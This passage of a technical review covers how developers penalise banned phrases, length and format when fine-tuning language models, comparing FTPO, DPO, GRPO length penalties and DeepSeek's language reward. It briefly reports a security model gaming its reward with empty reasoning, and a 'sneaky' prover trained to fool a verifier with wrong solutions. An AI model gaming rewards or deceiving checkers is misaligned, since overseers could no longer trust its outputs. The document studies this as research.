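A KL penalty would be the usual choice for the anchor, but it acts on probabilities, which depend on one another. Suppose the banned token has a probability of 60%, one alternative has 20%, and all other tokens share the remaining 20%. Lowering the banned token's logit by 2.3 divides its unnormalised probability by ten. After renormalisation, the banned token has 13%, the alternative 43% and the others 43%. The others' share has more than doubled although their logits have not changed. A KL penalty would push those logits down to compensate, while a squared-error penalty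 on them would still be zero.

That argument concerns the pressure during training; the ideal optimum under a KL penalty would also keep unrelated tokens in their original proportions. Paech and colleagues report no version of FTPO with a KL penalty, so it isn't clear how much the choice matters in practice. Squared error also has a weakness, because it is averaged over the whole vocabulary. With 250,000 other tokens, shifting all of their logits by 0.5 incurs the same penalty as shifting one logit by 250. The non-target term therefore prevents broad drift but barely restrains a single unrelated token.

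To test the margin and the target term, the researchers trained Gemma-3-12B on a set of 10,000 examples, stopping when the alternatives won 95% of the time or the data ran out. GPT-5 graded the stories on criteria including grammar, coherence and repetition.

| Version | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Change in banned token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.8 | – |
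| Default settings | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No target term | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
| Target term eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

With a margin of 16, the preference term stays active until an alternative is almost nine million times as probable as the banned token, so it effectively never switches off. The model trained with this margin repeated single words, so the last few percentage points of suppression evidently came with a large loss in output quality.

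### Suppression and capability

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same data, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the long-form stories. The diversity score averages several measures of varied vocabulary and is scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Gemma-3-12B | Banned patterns removed | MMLU | GSM8K | Long-form writing | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
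| Before training | – | 0.590 | 0.888 | 51.3 | 100.0 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 0.559 | 0.876 | 47.5 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 0.565 | 0.880 | 49.4 | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 0.592 | 0.889 | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 0.541 | 0.847 | 36.6 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 0.549 | 0.861 | 34.8 | 81.9 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 0.571 | 0.864 | 26.9 | 73.9 |

FTPO removed more of the banned patterns than DPO at every list size and did less damage on every measure. One reason is that the DPO loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the preferred and rejected tokens apart long after the preferred one is already more likely. DPO also learns from only one alternative per example, while FTPO uses several.

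The table overstates DPO's disadvantage, though, because all three DPO runs used β = 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO at β = 1 lost less than 1% of output quality and removed 74.7% of the patterns, while FTPO removed 94.4%.

The claim that FTPO maintains capability is only partly right. With 2,000 patterns, the MMLU score fell by 3.1 points, about 5% of the original. On the full test of roughly 14,000 questions, sampling error would be around half a point, so the fall is probably real for that model. Another training run might give a different figure. The drop of 1.2 points on GSM8K, which has about 1,300 questions, could easily be noise.

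The loss on MMLU unexpectedly disappeared with the longest list. Perhaps each pattern received less training when the list was longer, which would also explain why FTPO's suppression rate fell from 92.4% to 83.4%. This explanation fits DPO less well, because its MMLU scores also improved with longer lists but its suppression rate hardly changed. DPO's best MMLU score came from the model that wrote the worst long stories, so a developer who had checked only MMLU would have released the wrong model.

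Capability held up better in two other models, each tested with 1,000 banned patterns. Mistral-Small-3.2 produced 89.5% fewer banned patterns, while its MMLU score went from 0.812 to 0.811 and its GSM8K score from 0.900 to 0.895. Llama-3.3-70B also kept its scores, but it produced only 66.4% fewer banned patterns. Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer because the model was prone to repetition and other damage under preference training, so they protected its capability partly by accepting a weaker constraint.

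### When one habit replaces another

Simple arithmetic suggests that banning an overused word will often make the next most common alternative overused too. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara in 60% of stories and Lyra in 20%, and splits the rest among many names. If a ban removes Elara and the other names stay in proportion, Lyra will appear in half of all stories.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019. In conversations based on Wikipedia passages, a penalty on copying from the context cut copied sequences from 44% to 23% of the output, but repetition within the model's own replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. On another dataset the same penalty reduced both, so reducing copying doesn't always increase repetition within replies.

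A suppression rate counts only the patterns on the original list, so it does not show whether the model has substituted new habits for the banned ones. The Antislop pipeline can run further rounds to catch habits that emerge after the first ban, but the published configuration sets all quotas for new patterns in those rounds to zero. There is some evidence that substitution was limited. When Paech and colleagues compared models by their 200 most overused words and phrases, the FTPO version of Gemma was closer to human authors than any other model they tested.

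*Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) documents a substitution from start to finish. Kannike sampled answers from a teacher, kept those that passed a filter, and trained the model to give such answers without the teacher's plain-style prompt. The teacher was an altered version of the same small model. The filter used a slop score, a weighted count per 1,000 words of habits such as em dashes, lists of three and "it's not X, it's Y". The original model scored 121 on 40 prompts held back from training.

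After the second round the score was 9.9, and the writing was bad. Opinion pieces expressed no opinion, and one article cited an invented study. The model joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original had. Kannike traced this habit to an instruction in the teacher's prompt to join sentences with "because, so, but, which". The slop score did not count these joins, so the filter did not select against them, and two rounds of imitation made them more common.

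For the third round, Kannike rewrote the teacher's prompt and added checks for these joins, invented studies and answers that didn't follow their prompts. Only 161 answers passed. The model trained on them scored 12.5, used no em dashes and answered all 30 questions in a short factual quiz. It met the task checks 80% of the time, compared with 60% after round two and 78% for the original model. The joins fell from 1.4 to 0.3 per 100 words, still about six times the original model's rate. Its answers also include invented people and places, such as a coffee shop on Maple Street run by a woman named Maria. Kannike attributes this to the filter, which rewarded concrete detail.

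The experiment is small, and no readers have judged the results blind. The released model scored 10.2 in one test and 12.5 in another, so the rise in the score between rounds may be noise. The origin of the ", which" habit is much better established, since the phrase was in the prompt and the habit became weaker when Kannike changed the prompt and filtered for it.

Commercial models show a similar turnover on a larger scale. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing company Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with articles on the same topics by nine models. A "tell" is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses at least twice as often as people do. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both.

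Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), an October update, added Claude Opus 5.5, which used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5 but had 2,548 tells, only 4% fewer. It used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "this matters" at 116 times the human rate. Contrasts come closest to a direct swap of one phrasing for another. The Ukrainian news report *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (Сизов, 2026) says the model now avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but still writes "it's more than X, it's Y". Graphite found one such pattern at 98 times the human rate.

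The comparison is more favourable to Claude over a longer period. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) gives Graphite's count of tells for Opus 4 as 3,746, so the number has fallen by about a third since then. By Graphite's measure, Opus 5.5's overall choice of words is also 19% closer to human writing than its predecessor's.

The reduction in em dashes overshot the human rate. In these articles, Opus 5 used 2.92 per 1,000 words, about the same as the human writers, while Opus 5.5 uses 0.015. Graphite's definition of a tell covers only overuse, so the em dash was no longer a tell in Opus 5's articles, and its near-absence now does not count as one either. Em dashes were more common in chatbot answers. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese report on data from the model-comparison site Arena, gives a fall there from 15.2 to 0.8 per 1,000 words.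 Semicolons also fell, from 6.10 to 1.64, so they did not replace the dashes. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0, which suggests that full stops replaced them instead.

Using fewer em dashes does not necessarily make a model's answers more natural. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026) reports a comparison of Claude Fable 5.2 with the older Fable 5.1 on 900 questions. Em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one in every 20 answers, but Fable 5.2 had only an estimated 25% chance of being judged the more natural. Its answers were also 43% shorter, so the judgement may have little to do with dashes.

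None of these measurements shows that suppressing one habit caused another. Successive models differ in many ways, and Anthropic has not said what training change removed the dashes. Druck told Franzen that developers have probably targeted well-known tells, but called this a guess. A proper test would need a control model trained on the same data and a new count of every phrase in both models' output.

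Developers can still make substitution less likely. A penalty like that of Li and colleagues, which stops once usage falls to the human frequency, would not have almost eliminated the em dash. When a habit has a known cause, it is better to remove the cause. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward for one personality and then withdrew that reward, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

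### Adding a style while the model writes

A developer can also leave the weights alone and add a preference for a style at each step of writing. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a very small model. Ahmed counted which words follow one another in *Don Quixote*, in news headlines and in scientific abstracts, and turned each set of counts into a style prior, a table of how probable each next token is in that style. During writing, the method changes the logit z of each token found in the table:

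new z = z + λ · Σ w · log P

P is the token's probability in the style, the sum covers contexts of zero, one and two preceding tokens, and w gives longer contexts more weight. Ahmed tried 14 values of λ from 0 to 1 on each of the three collections. Only λ = 0.1 on *Don Quixote* clearly helped. The text became 24.7% less surprising under the style table, and its perplexity under the original model halved. Every other non-zero λ made the style worse on *Don Quixote*, as did every non-zero λ on headlines and abstracts. High values produced incoherent text.

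Simply asking for the style of Cervantes worked much better, improving the same style measure by 76.7%. LoRA fine-tuning, which Ahmed tested only on headlines, improved it by 93.3%.

The formula may explain much of the failure. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the method lowers the logits of tokens in the style table and leaves the rest unchanged. At λ = 1, a token that follows the last two words 1% of the time in *Don Quixote* loses about 2.8 from its logit from that context alone, while a token that Cervantes never used there loses nothing. This fits Ahmed's finding that the share of common headline words in headline-style output fell from 83% to 45% as λ rose to 0.9. A version that also penalised the missing tokens might do better, so the experiment is weak evidence against style priors in general.

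## Penalties on the length of answers and reasoning

Developers penalize length because preference training makes chat answers longer, RL often makes written reasoning longer, and every extra token takes time and costs money. A program can count tokens as easily as it can count banned words, but a length penalty applies equally to padding and to the step that solves a problem.

### Why preference training lengthens answers

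People who compare two answers tend to prefer the longer one even when both are equally good, and reward models learn this preference from them. The bias in the data is small, though. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, with DPO on two sets of human comparisons. In conversations with an assistant, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

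The form of the DPO loss partly explains this. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so training has more terms to raise when the preferred answer is longer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference training, notes that the loss encourages verbosity whenever the preferred answers are systematically longer. The preference pairs also contain few very long answers, so the model learns little from them about when an answer is too long.

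Park and colleagues went back to the RL objective that underlies DPO and subtracted α from the reward for every token. Carrying this change through the derivation adds one term to the DPO loss, inside the function σ:

α · ( |y⁺| − |y⁻| )

Here |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers. When the preferred answer is longer, the new term already explains part of the preference, and the model learns less from the pair. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the starting weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

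The length term kept answers close to their length before DPO. Win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, hardly changed, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. A stronger anchor penalty also shortened the answers, but it held back other improvements too. At equal length, models with a weak anchor and the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on conversations and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

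Later methods mostly change how DPO counts tokens. SimPO replaces the sum of log-probabilities with the average per token. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two other methods. SamPO samples tokens so that both answers contribute evenly, and LIFT adds length instructions to the training prompts so that the model learns to follow a requested length.

### Rewarding short correct answers

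With reasoning models, a program can often check the final answer, and developers use RL. The simplest length penalty, which Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, take as their starting point, is

reward = 1 − γ · length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The weight γ is small enough that a correct answer normally still gets a higher reward than a wrong one. A wrong answer gets zero reward whatever its length, so giving up early doesn't increase the reward.

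Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and training compares each answer with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. The average reward is 1 − 2,500γ and the standard deviation is about 1,118γ. The shortest answer's reward is 1,500γ above the average, so its advantage is 1,500γ / 1,118γ ≈ 1.34. Because γ cancels, the four advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whatever γ is. The scale of the lengths cancels as well, so answers of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens would get the same four advantages.

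If the group also contains four wrong answers, most of the spread in rewards comes from correctness, and γ matters again:

| Length of correct answer | All correct, any γ | Half correct, γ = 0.00001 | Half correct, γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.34 | +1.03 | +1.37 |
| 2,000 | +0.45 | +1.01 | +1.11 |
| 3,000 | −0.45 | +0.99 | +0.85 |
| 4,000 | −1.34 | +0.97 | +0.59 |

At γ = 0.00001, the gap between the shortest and longest correct answers is 0.06 when half the answers are wrong and 2.68 when all are right, about 44 times as large. Lowering γ to protect hard questions therefore does not reduce the length pressure on easy ones. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same cancellation in *APR*. GRPO also adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this matters only when the rewards are almost identical.

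The cancellation also affects wrong answers if the reward penalises their length. A group containing only wrong answers would otherwise provide no training signal, but with the penalty it trains the model at full strength to make its wrong answers shorter. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) identifies this as a cause of unstable training and applies the length reward only to correct answers.

### When easy questions set the length

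As a model improves, there are more questions that it always answers correctly. In one run in *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), these grew to nearly 40% of each batch. A model that learns to be brief on these easy questions can become brief on hard ones too.

In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained Logos, a model with 10 billion parameters, in an RL stage that rewarded brevity. Three quarters of the prompts asked for tool calls or particular formats, which need only a few hundred tokens, and the rest were mathematics. After 198 steps, the score on following instructions had risen from 71.1% to 84.5%. But accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had fallen from 52.0% to 43.4%, and the median answer length from 13,857 tokens to 2,687, even though the training prompts contained no science. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 60%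 to 40%.

Vollmer then trained a version for reasoning with a different reward. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer, and a wrong answer earned 0. If a share p of the answers is correct, the group average is 0.75p. When p exceeds two thirds, this average is above 0.5, so every correct answer longer than the median gets a negative advantage. Subtracting the group average was enough to cause this. γ-style cancellation played no part, because Vollmer divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

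With the new training, GPQA accuracy rose from 35.9% to 43.9% by step 40, with a median length of only 1,122 tokens. By step 78, more groups had passed the two-thirds threshold and accuracy had fallen to 34.3%. Vollmer's remedy replaces any negative advantage of a correct answer with zero. This weakens the pressure towards short answers but doesn't remove it, because making short answers more probable still leaves less probability for long ones. Vollmer used the remedy for later models but did not repeat the reasoning run with it, so the diagnosis is well argued but only partly tested.

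### Scaling the penalty by difficulty

Peng and colleagues name two faults in the simple reward. "Dilution of length baseline" arises because wrong answers earn zero and lower the group average. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is

(1 − ρ) − γ · ( length − ρ · L )

where ρ is the share of correct answers and L their average length. If half the answers are correct and these average 2,500 tokens, the formula compares each one with 1,250 tokens, so almost all of them look too long.

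This description makes the fault sound worse than it is. The same expression can be written as

(1 − ρ) · (1 − γL) − γ · ( length − L )

Correct answers are still ranked fairly against each other by length, but the value of being correct falls. At γ = 0.0001, it falls by 25% if correct answers average 2,500 tokens and by 80% if they average 8,000. This dilution is therefore mainly a problem for hard questions that need long answers.

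"Difficulty-penalty mismatch" means that one fixed γ cannot suit every question. Peng and colleagues argue that it is too strong for hard questions and too weak for easy ones. To correct both faults, their method, DDCA, calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the length advantage by ρ, so the penalty fades on questions that the model usually gets wrong. They tested it on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

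| | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| RL, no length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| RL, fixed penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The fixed penalty shortened answers to GSM8K's easy school problems by 75% but AIME answers by only 16%, as expected from the cancellation of γ. The fixed-penalty runs also used GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, while DDCA omits this step, so some of DDCA's benefit may come from that change.

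Without the factor ρ, DDCA's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while its score on easier mathematics stayed the same. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the size of the drop is uncertain even with 16 attempts at each.

Other methods use the group similarly. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, favours shorter correct answers only when the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold, and shows similar reward curves with shorter outputs. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of each group, and rewards longer answers to that question if the longer half is more accurate. This can correct a model that reasons too little, though a group of 16 gives only a rough estimate of which half is more accurate.

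### Truncation with better optimisation

Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy falls because of flaws in the RL algorithm, and that the choice of penalty matters much less. They tested this by making three changes to GRPO while using the crudest penalty, truncation, which gives zero reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens.

They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, because truncation makes rewards noisy and a group of 16 gives a poor estimate of their spread. With this change, accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 3 points higher at a similar length. For graded penalties, it should also restore much of the effect of γ, because hard questions in a batch keep the standard deviation large.

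They also relaxed a limit on how quickly a token can become more probable. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% relative to the model that generated the answers, and they raised this limit to 28%. The old limit mostly affected improbable tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning.

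Finally, they discarded groups in which every answer earned zero or every answer earned one, and sampled new questions to fill the batch. Early in training, all 16 answers to nearly half the questions earned zero because they were wrong or too long. Without the filter, answers shrank to about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to easy questions. That can't be the whole explanation, since under truncation a group of correct answers within the limit has equal rewards and therefore zero advantages.

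The full recipe, DLER, shortened the average answer of the 7B version of DeepSeek's model from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. The model's mean accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. A variant that lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions the model usually answers correctly shortened answers by roughly another 10%, with almost the same accuracy.

### Penalising only part of the reasoning

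With a penalty on total length, the model must learn which tokens are unnecessary. Chang and colleagues instead penalise only the text after the first appearance of the final answer. In the 1.5B model, this text made up about 40% of the reasoning, whether the answer was right or wrong. On one mathematics test, the first complete answer matched the final one in 96% of cases, so the later checking rarely changed the answer. Their method, APR, uses the reward 1 − γ · length, where length counts only the text after the first answer. It discards groups in which every answer is correct, because γ would have no effect on them.

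APR cut the 1.5B model's answers by 53%, and mean accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. In the same comparison, DLER, which uses plain truncation, reached 54.9% with answers only 2% longer than APR's. APR was less accurate even though it left less of the redundant checking it is meant to remove (14% of the reasoning, against 23% for DLER).

SWAP, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, spreads the penalty over the whole chain of reasoning:

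1. It divides the reasoning into steps of roughly 350 tokens.
2. After each step, it measures how probable the model finds the correct answer. A step that raises this probability counts as useful.
3. If a correct answer is longer than the median correct answer in its group, the excess sets a total penalty.
4. Steps that contributed little receive most of that penalty.

SWAP also rewards progress directly. On the 1.5B model it reduced the average length from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and raised accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. When the researchers divided the same penalty evenly among the steps, accuracy was also 53.4%, but answers averaged 4,676 tokens. Targeting the penalty therefore shortened answers by a quarter without lowering average accuracy, although accuracy on AIME 2025 was 2.1 points lower.

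SWAP would penalise a step that matters but doesn't immediately make the answer more probable, such as one that rules out a tempting mistake. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses a predicted importance score for each step to weaken negative updates on the important ones.

### Can a model become both shorter and more accurate?

Liu and colleagues also combined their recipe with other penalties from earlier work. All the resulting models lay along one frontier, the curve that shows the best accuracy available at each length. Changing the penalty moved a model along this curve, so shorter answers cost some accuracy. Yet most papers on length penalties, including theirs, report gains in both. The four methods below all started from the 1.5B model:

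| Method | Accuracy before | RL without length penalty | With the method | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLER | 51.7% | – | 56.7% | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| SWAP | 47.7% | 52.5% | 53.4% | 9,775 | 3,486 |
| APR | 44.7% | – | 52.0% | 5,195 | 2,449 |
| DDCA | 65.0% | 68.1% | 68.5% | 6,612 | 4,908 |

The rows use different tests and settings, so results can only be compared within a row. Where a method has a version without a length penalty, that version achieved most of the gain in accuracy, with 4.8 of 5.7 points for SWAP (which still had the reward for progress) and 3.1 of 3.5 for DDCA. The starting model had not reached the frontier, so more RL made it more accurate and its output somewhat shorter. The penalty then removed more tokens.

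The limit on answer length during testing inflates some gains in accuracy. When Chang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens on AIME 2024, the original model was still reasoning at the limit in 73% of its attempts. It scored 19.2%, compared with 29.8% when Liu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens. A model that has learned to finish in time gains accuracy under the tighter limit even if it reasons no better.

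The strongest evidence against a single frontier is that SWAP saved a quarter of the tokens at equal accuracy, but that experiment did not use DLER's optimisation. On AIME 2024, DLER with plain truncation used far fewer tokens than SWAP, and the differences in accuracy were too small to mean much. At 1.5B, DLER scored 34.4% with 3,551 tokens and SWAP 33.9% with 4,915. At 7B, DLER scored 55.6% with 3,230 tokens and SWAP 56.5% with 5,744. So far, improving the optimisation has worked better than refining the penalty, but Liu and colleagues tried no step-level penalty, and their frontier comes from one 7B model on mathematics. Combining SWAP's penalty with DLER's optimisation would test more directly whether there is a single frontier.

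It is also harder to shorten answers and raise accuracy together when the starting model is already strong. Liu and colleagues applied a similar method to an 8B model from Nvidia and cut its answers by about 55%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. This raised the average length from 2,735 tokens to 3,237, still well below the original 5,996.

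### Outside mathematics

The clearest harm from a length penalty appeared on CL-bench, a reading test of 1,899 tasks in which a model has to apply rules and facts from a long document. An answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on such tasks, first with SFT and then with RL. They repeated the RL stage with a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and reduced the reward to zero at 16,000.

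| | CL-bench | Median reasoning, tokens | Median answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 22.8% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| After RL | 24.6% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| After RL with length penalty | 20.9% | 4,012 | 1,754 |

The penalty lowered the score by 3.7 points, well beyond the sampling error for a test of this size. This put the model slightly below the SFT model, though that difference could be noise. The median reasoning trace was about 4,000 tokens, half the length allowed without a penalty. DLER without its filter similarly shortened outputs more than its limit required. A limit in the reward is therefore a poor predictor of how long a model's outputs will be after training. The experiment tested only one penalty in one run, so a gentler penalty might have lowered the score less.

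Many chatbot tasks have no single correct answer, so a reward model scores the quality of each response. The scores of good and mediocre answers may differ only slightly, and a length term can easily outweigh the difference. Suppose an answer scores slightly above its group's average. If other answers in the group receive a bonus for being short, the average may rise above that answer's reward, and training would then make the answer less probable even though its reward has not changed.

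In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that an existing length penalty changed the sign of 11.7% of advantages when quality scores were graded, but only 0.3% when the same scores were reduced to pass or fail. Their method, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to answers that are both better than average and relatively short. The bonus shrinks when the good answers differ clearly in quality, and it cannot change an advantage's sign.

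In the QGLAS experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on instructions, writing and decision support. RL for quality alone raised its average score from 20.5 to 32.0, with 4,207 tokens per response. QGLAS scored 32.3 with 2,845 tokens, while two methods that put length into the reward scored 29.2 and 29.1 at about the same length as QGLAS. QGLAS gained 2.3 points on creative writing but lost about a point each on following instructions and on difficult prompts. The three length-control methods used the same data, quality reward and RL algorithm, so the way the length term entered the training made a difference of about 3 points in this comparison.

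## Rewards for readable, single-language and well-formatted answers

Developers also use RL to make a model reason in one language, write solutions that a person can check, or put its answers in a fixed layout. A program or a second model scores how well the output meets the requirement, and the developer combines that score with the reward for a correct answer. The way they combine the two determines how much accuracy the model may lose to meet the requirement.

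### Bonuses and gates

A bonus adds the format score to the task reward:

reward = task + w · format

A gate pays the task reward only if the format is right:

reward = task · format

If both scores are either 0 or 1, the possible rewards are:

| Answer | Bonus, w = 1 | Bonus, w = 0.1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, right format | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
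| Wrong, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it writes freely and 60% of the time when it keeps to the format. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a formatted answer earns a bonus of w, free answers earn 0.8 on average and formatted ones 0.6 + w, so training favours the format only if w is above 0.2. A gate instead gives no reward to answers that break the format. Training then favours the format however much it lowers accuracy, as long as some formatted answers are right.

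A gate also slows early learning. If 20% of answers are correct and 5% have the right format, and the two are independent, only 1% of answers are rewarded. With groups of 16 answers, about 15% of groups contain a rewarded answer, and the rest provide no training signal. With a bonus, correct answers are rewarded in any format, and 97% of groups contain at least one. The slow start under a gate is one more reason to teach an unfamiliar format from examples before RL.

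A format bonus and a gate also affect wrong answers differently. With an anchor penalty and ideal training, a bonus multiplies the probability of every formatted answer by the same factor, whether it is right or wrong. A gate raises the probability only of answers that are both correct and formatted, so wrong answers would keep their old mix of formats. In practice, the model probably learns to format wrong answers too.

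The Chinese company DeepSeek used a format bonus to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that accuracy and format had equal weight, and that the format check required the model to put its reasoning between two fixed markers. If each part is worth one point, a wrong answer with the markers earned as much as a right answer without them. This does little harm once the model has learned to use the markers, because training subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the bonus when every answer in the group has them.

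A model can pass a check for markers with any text between them. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a cybersecurity model with RL that at first rewarded only the final answer. The model gave correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, such as the single word "No" for every prompt. They then penalized missing markers and very short or repetitive reasoning. This catches empty reasoning, but long, varied nonsense would still pass.

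### Keeping the reasoning in one language

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining data. An anchor penalty could not have held the language steady for long, because its weight was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

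language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added this graded bonus directly to the rest of the reward. Reasoning that is 90% English can gain 0.1 by becoming entirely English. If a correct answer is worth one point, the change raises the expected reward as long as it lowers accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. But because DeepSeek used GRPO, the bonus's weight cancels whenever the answers in a group differ only in language, just as the weight of a length penalty can cancel.

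DeepSeek measured the effect of the language-consistency reward on a 7B model rather than R1 itself. It had fine-tuned this model on R1's data. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during RL without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on a mathematics test and slightly lower on a coding test. The preprint shows this as curves and gives no figure for the loss. The main text of the journal version mentions only a slight degradation in performance, which suggests a more general loss than one coding test on one small model can establish.

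The scores from R1's own training give some idea of how readable reasoning compares with unrestricted reasoning, though they do not isolate the effect of the language reward either. In the table, Dev1 is the model after SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and Dev2 is the model after further RL with the language reward. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

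| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Dev1's low mathematics scores are not a fair measure of how readability affects accuracy, because Dev1 had received no RL. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small set of examples. The final R1 is a better comparison. It scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and much higher on coding, but 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA. The lower scores are consistent with readable reasoning reducing accuracy somewhat, but the two models also differed in their data and in how much RL they received.

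### What a checkable solution costs

It is harder for a program to check whether a person could follow an argument than to count its English words. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, made an early measurement of how much accuracy is lost by training a model to write clearly. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with RL on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer, worked through the same question in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training. As training continued, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate. OpenAI, where the research took place, reported that they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions.

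To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model, the prover, receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it is paid for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
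3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The sneaky solutions force the verifier to look for errors, because it can no longer tell right from wrong by how tidy a solution looks. After several rounds, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the starting model's. The helpful solutions were much more accurate than the starting model's but less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall called the legibility tax.

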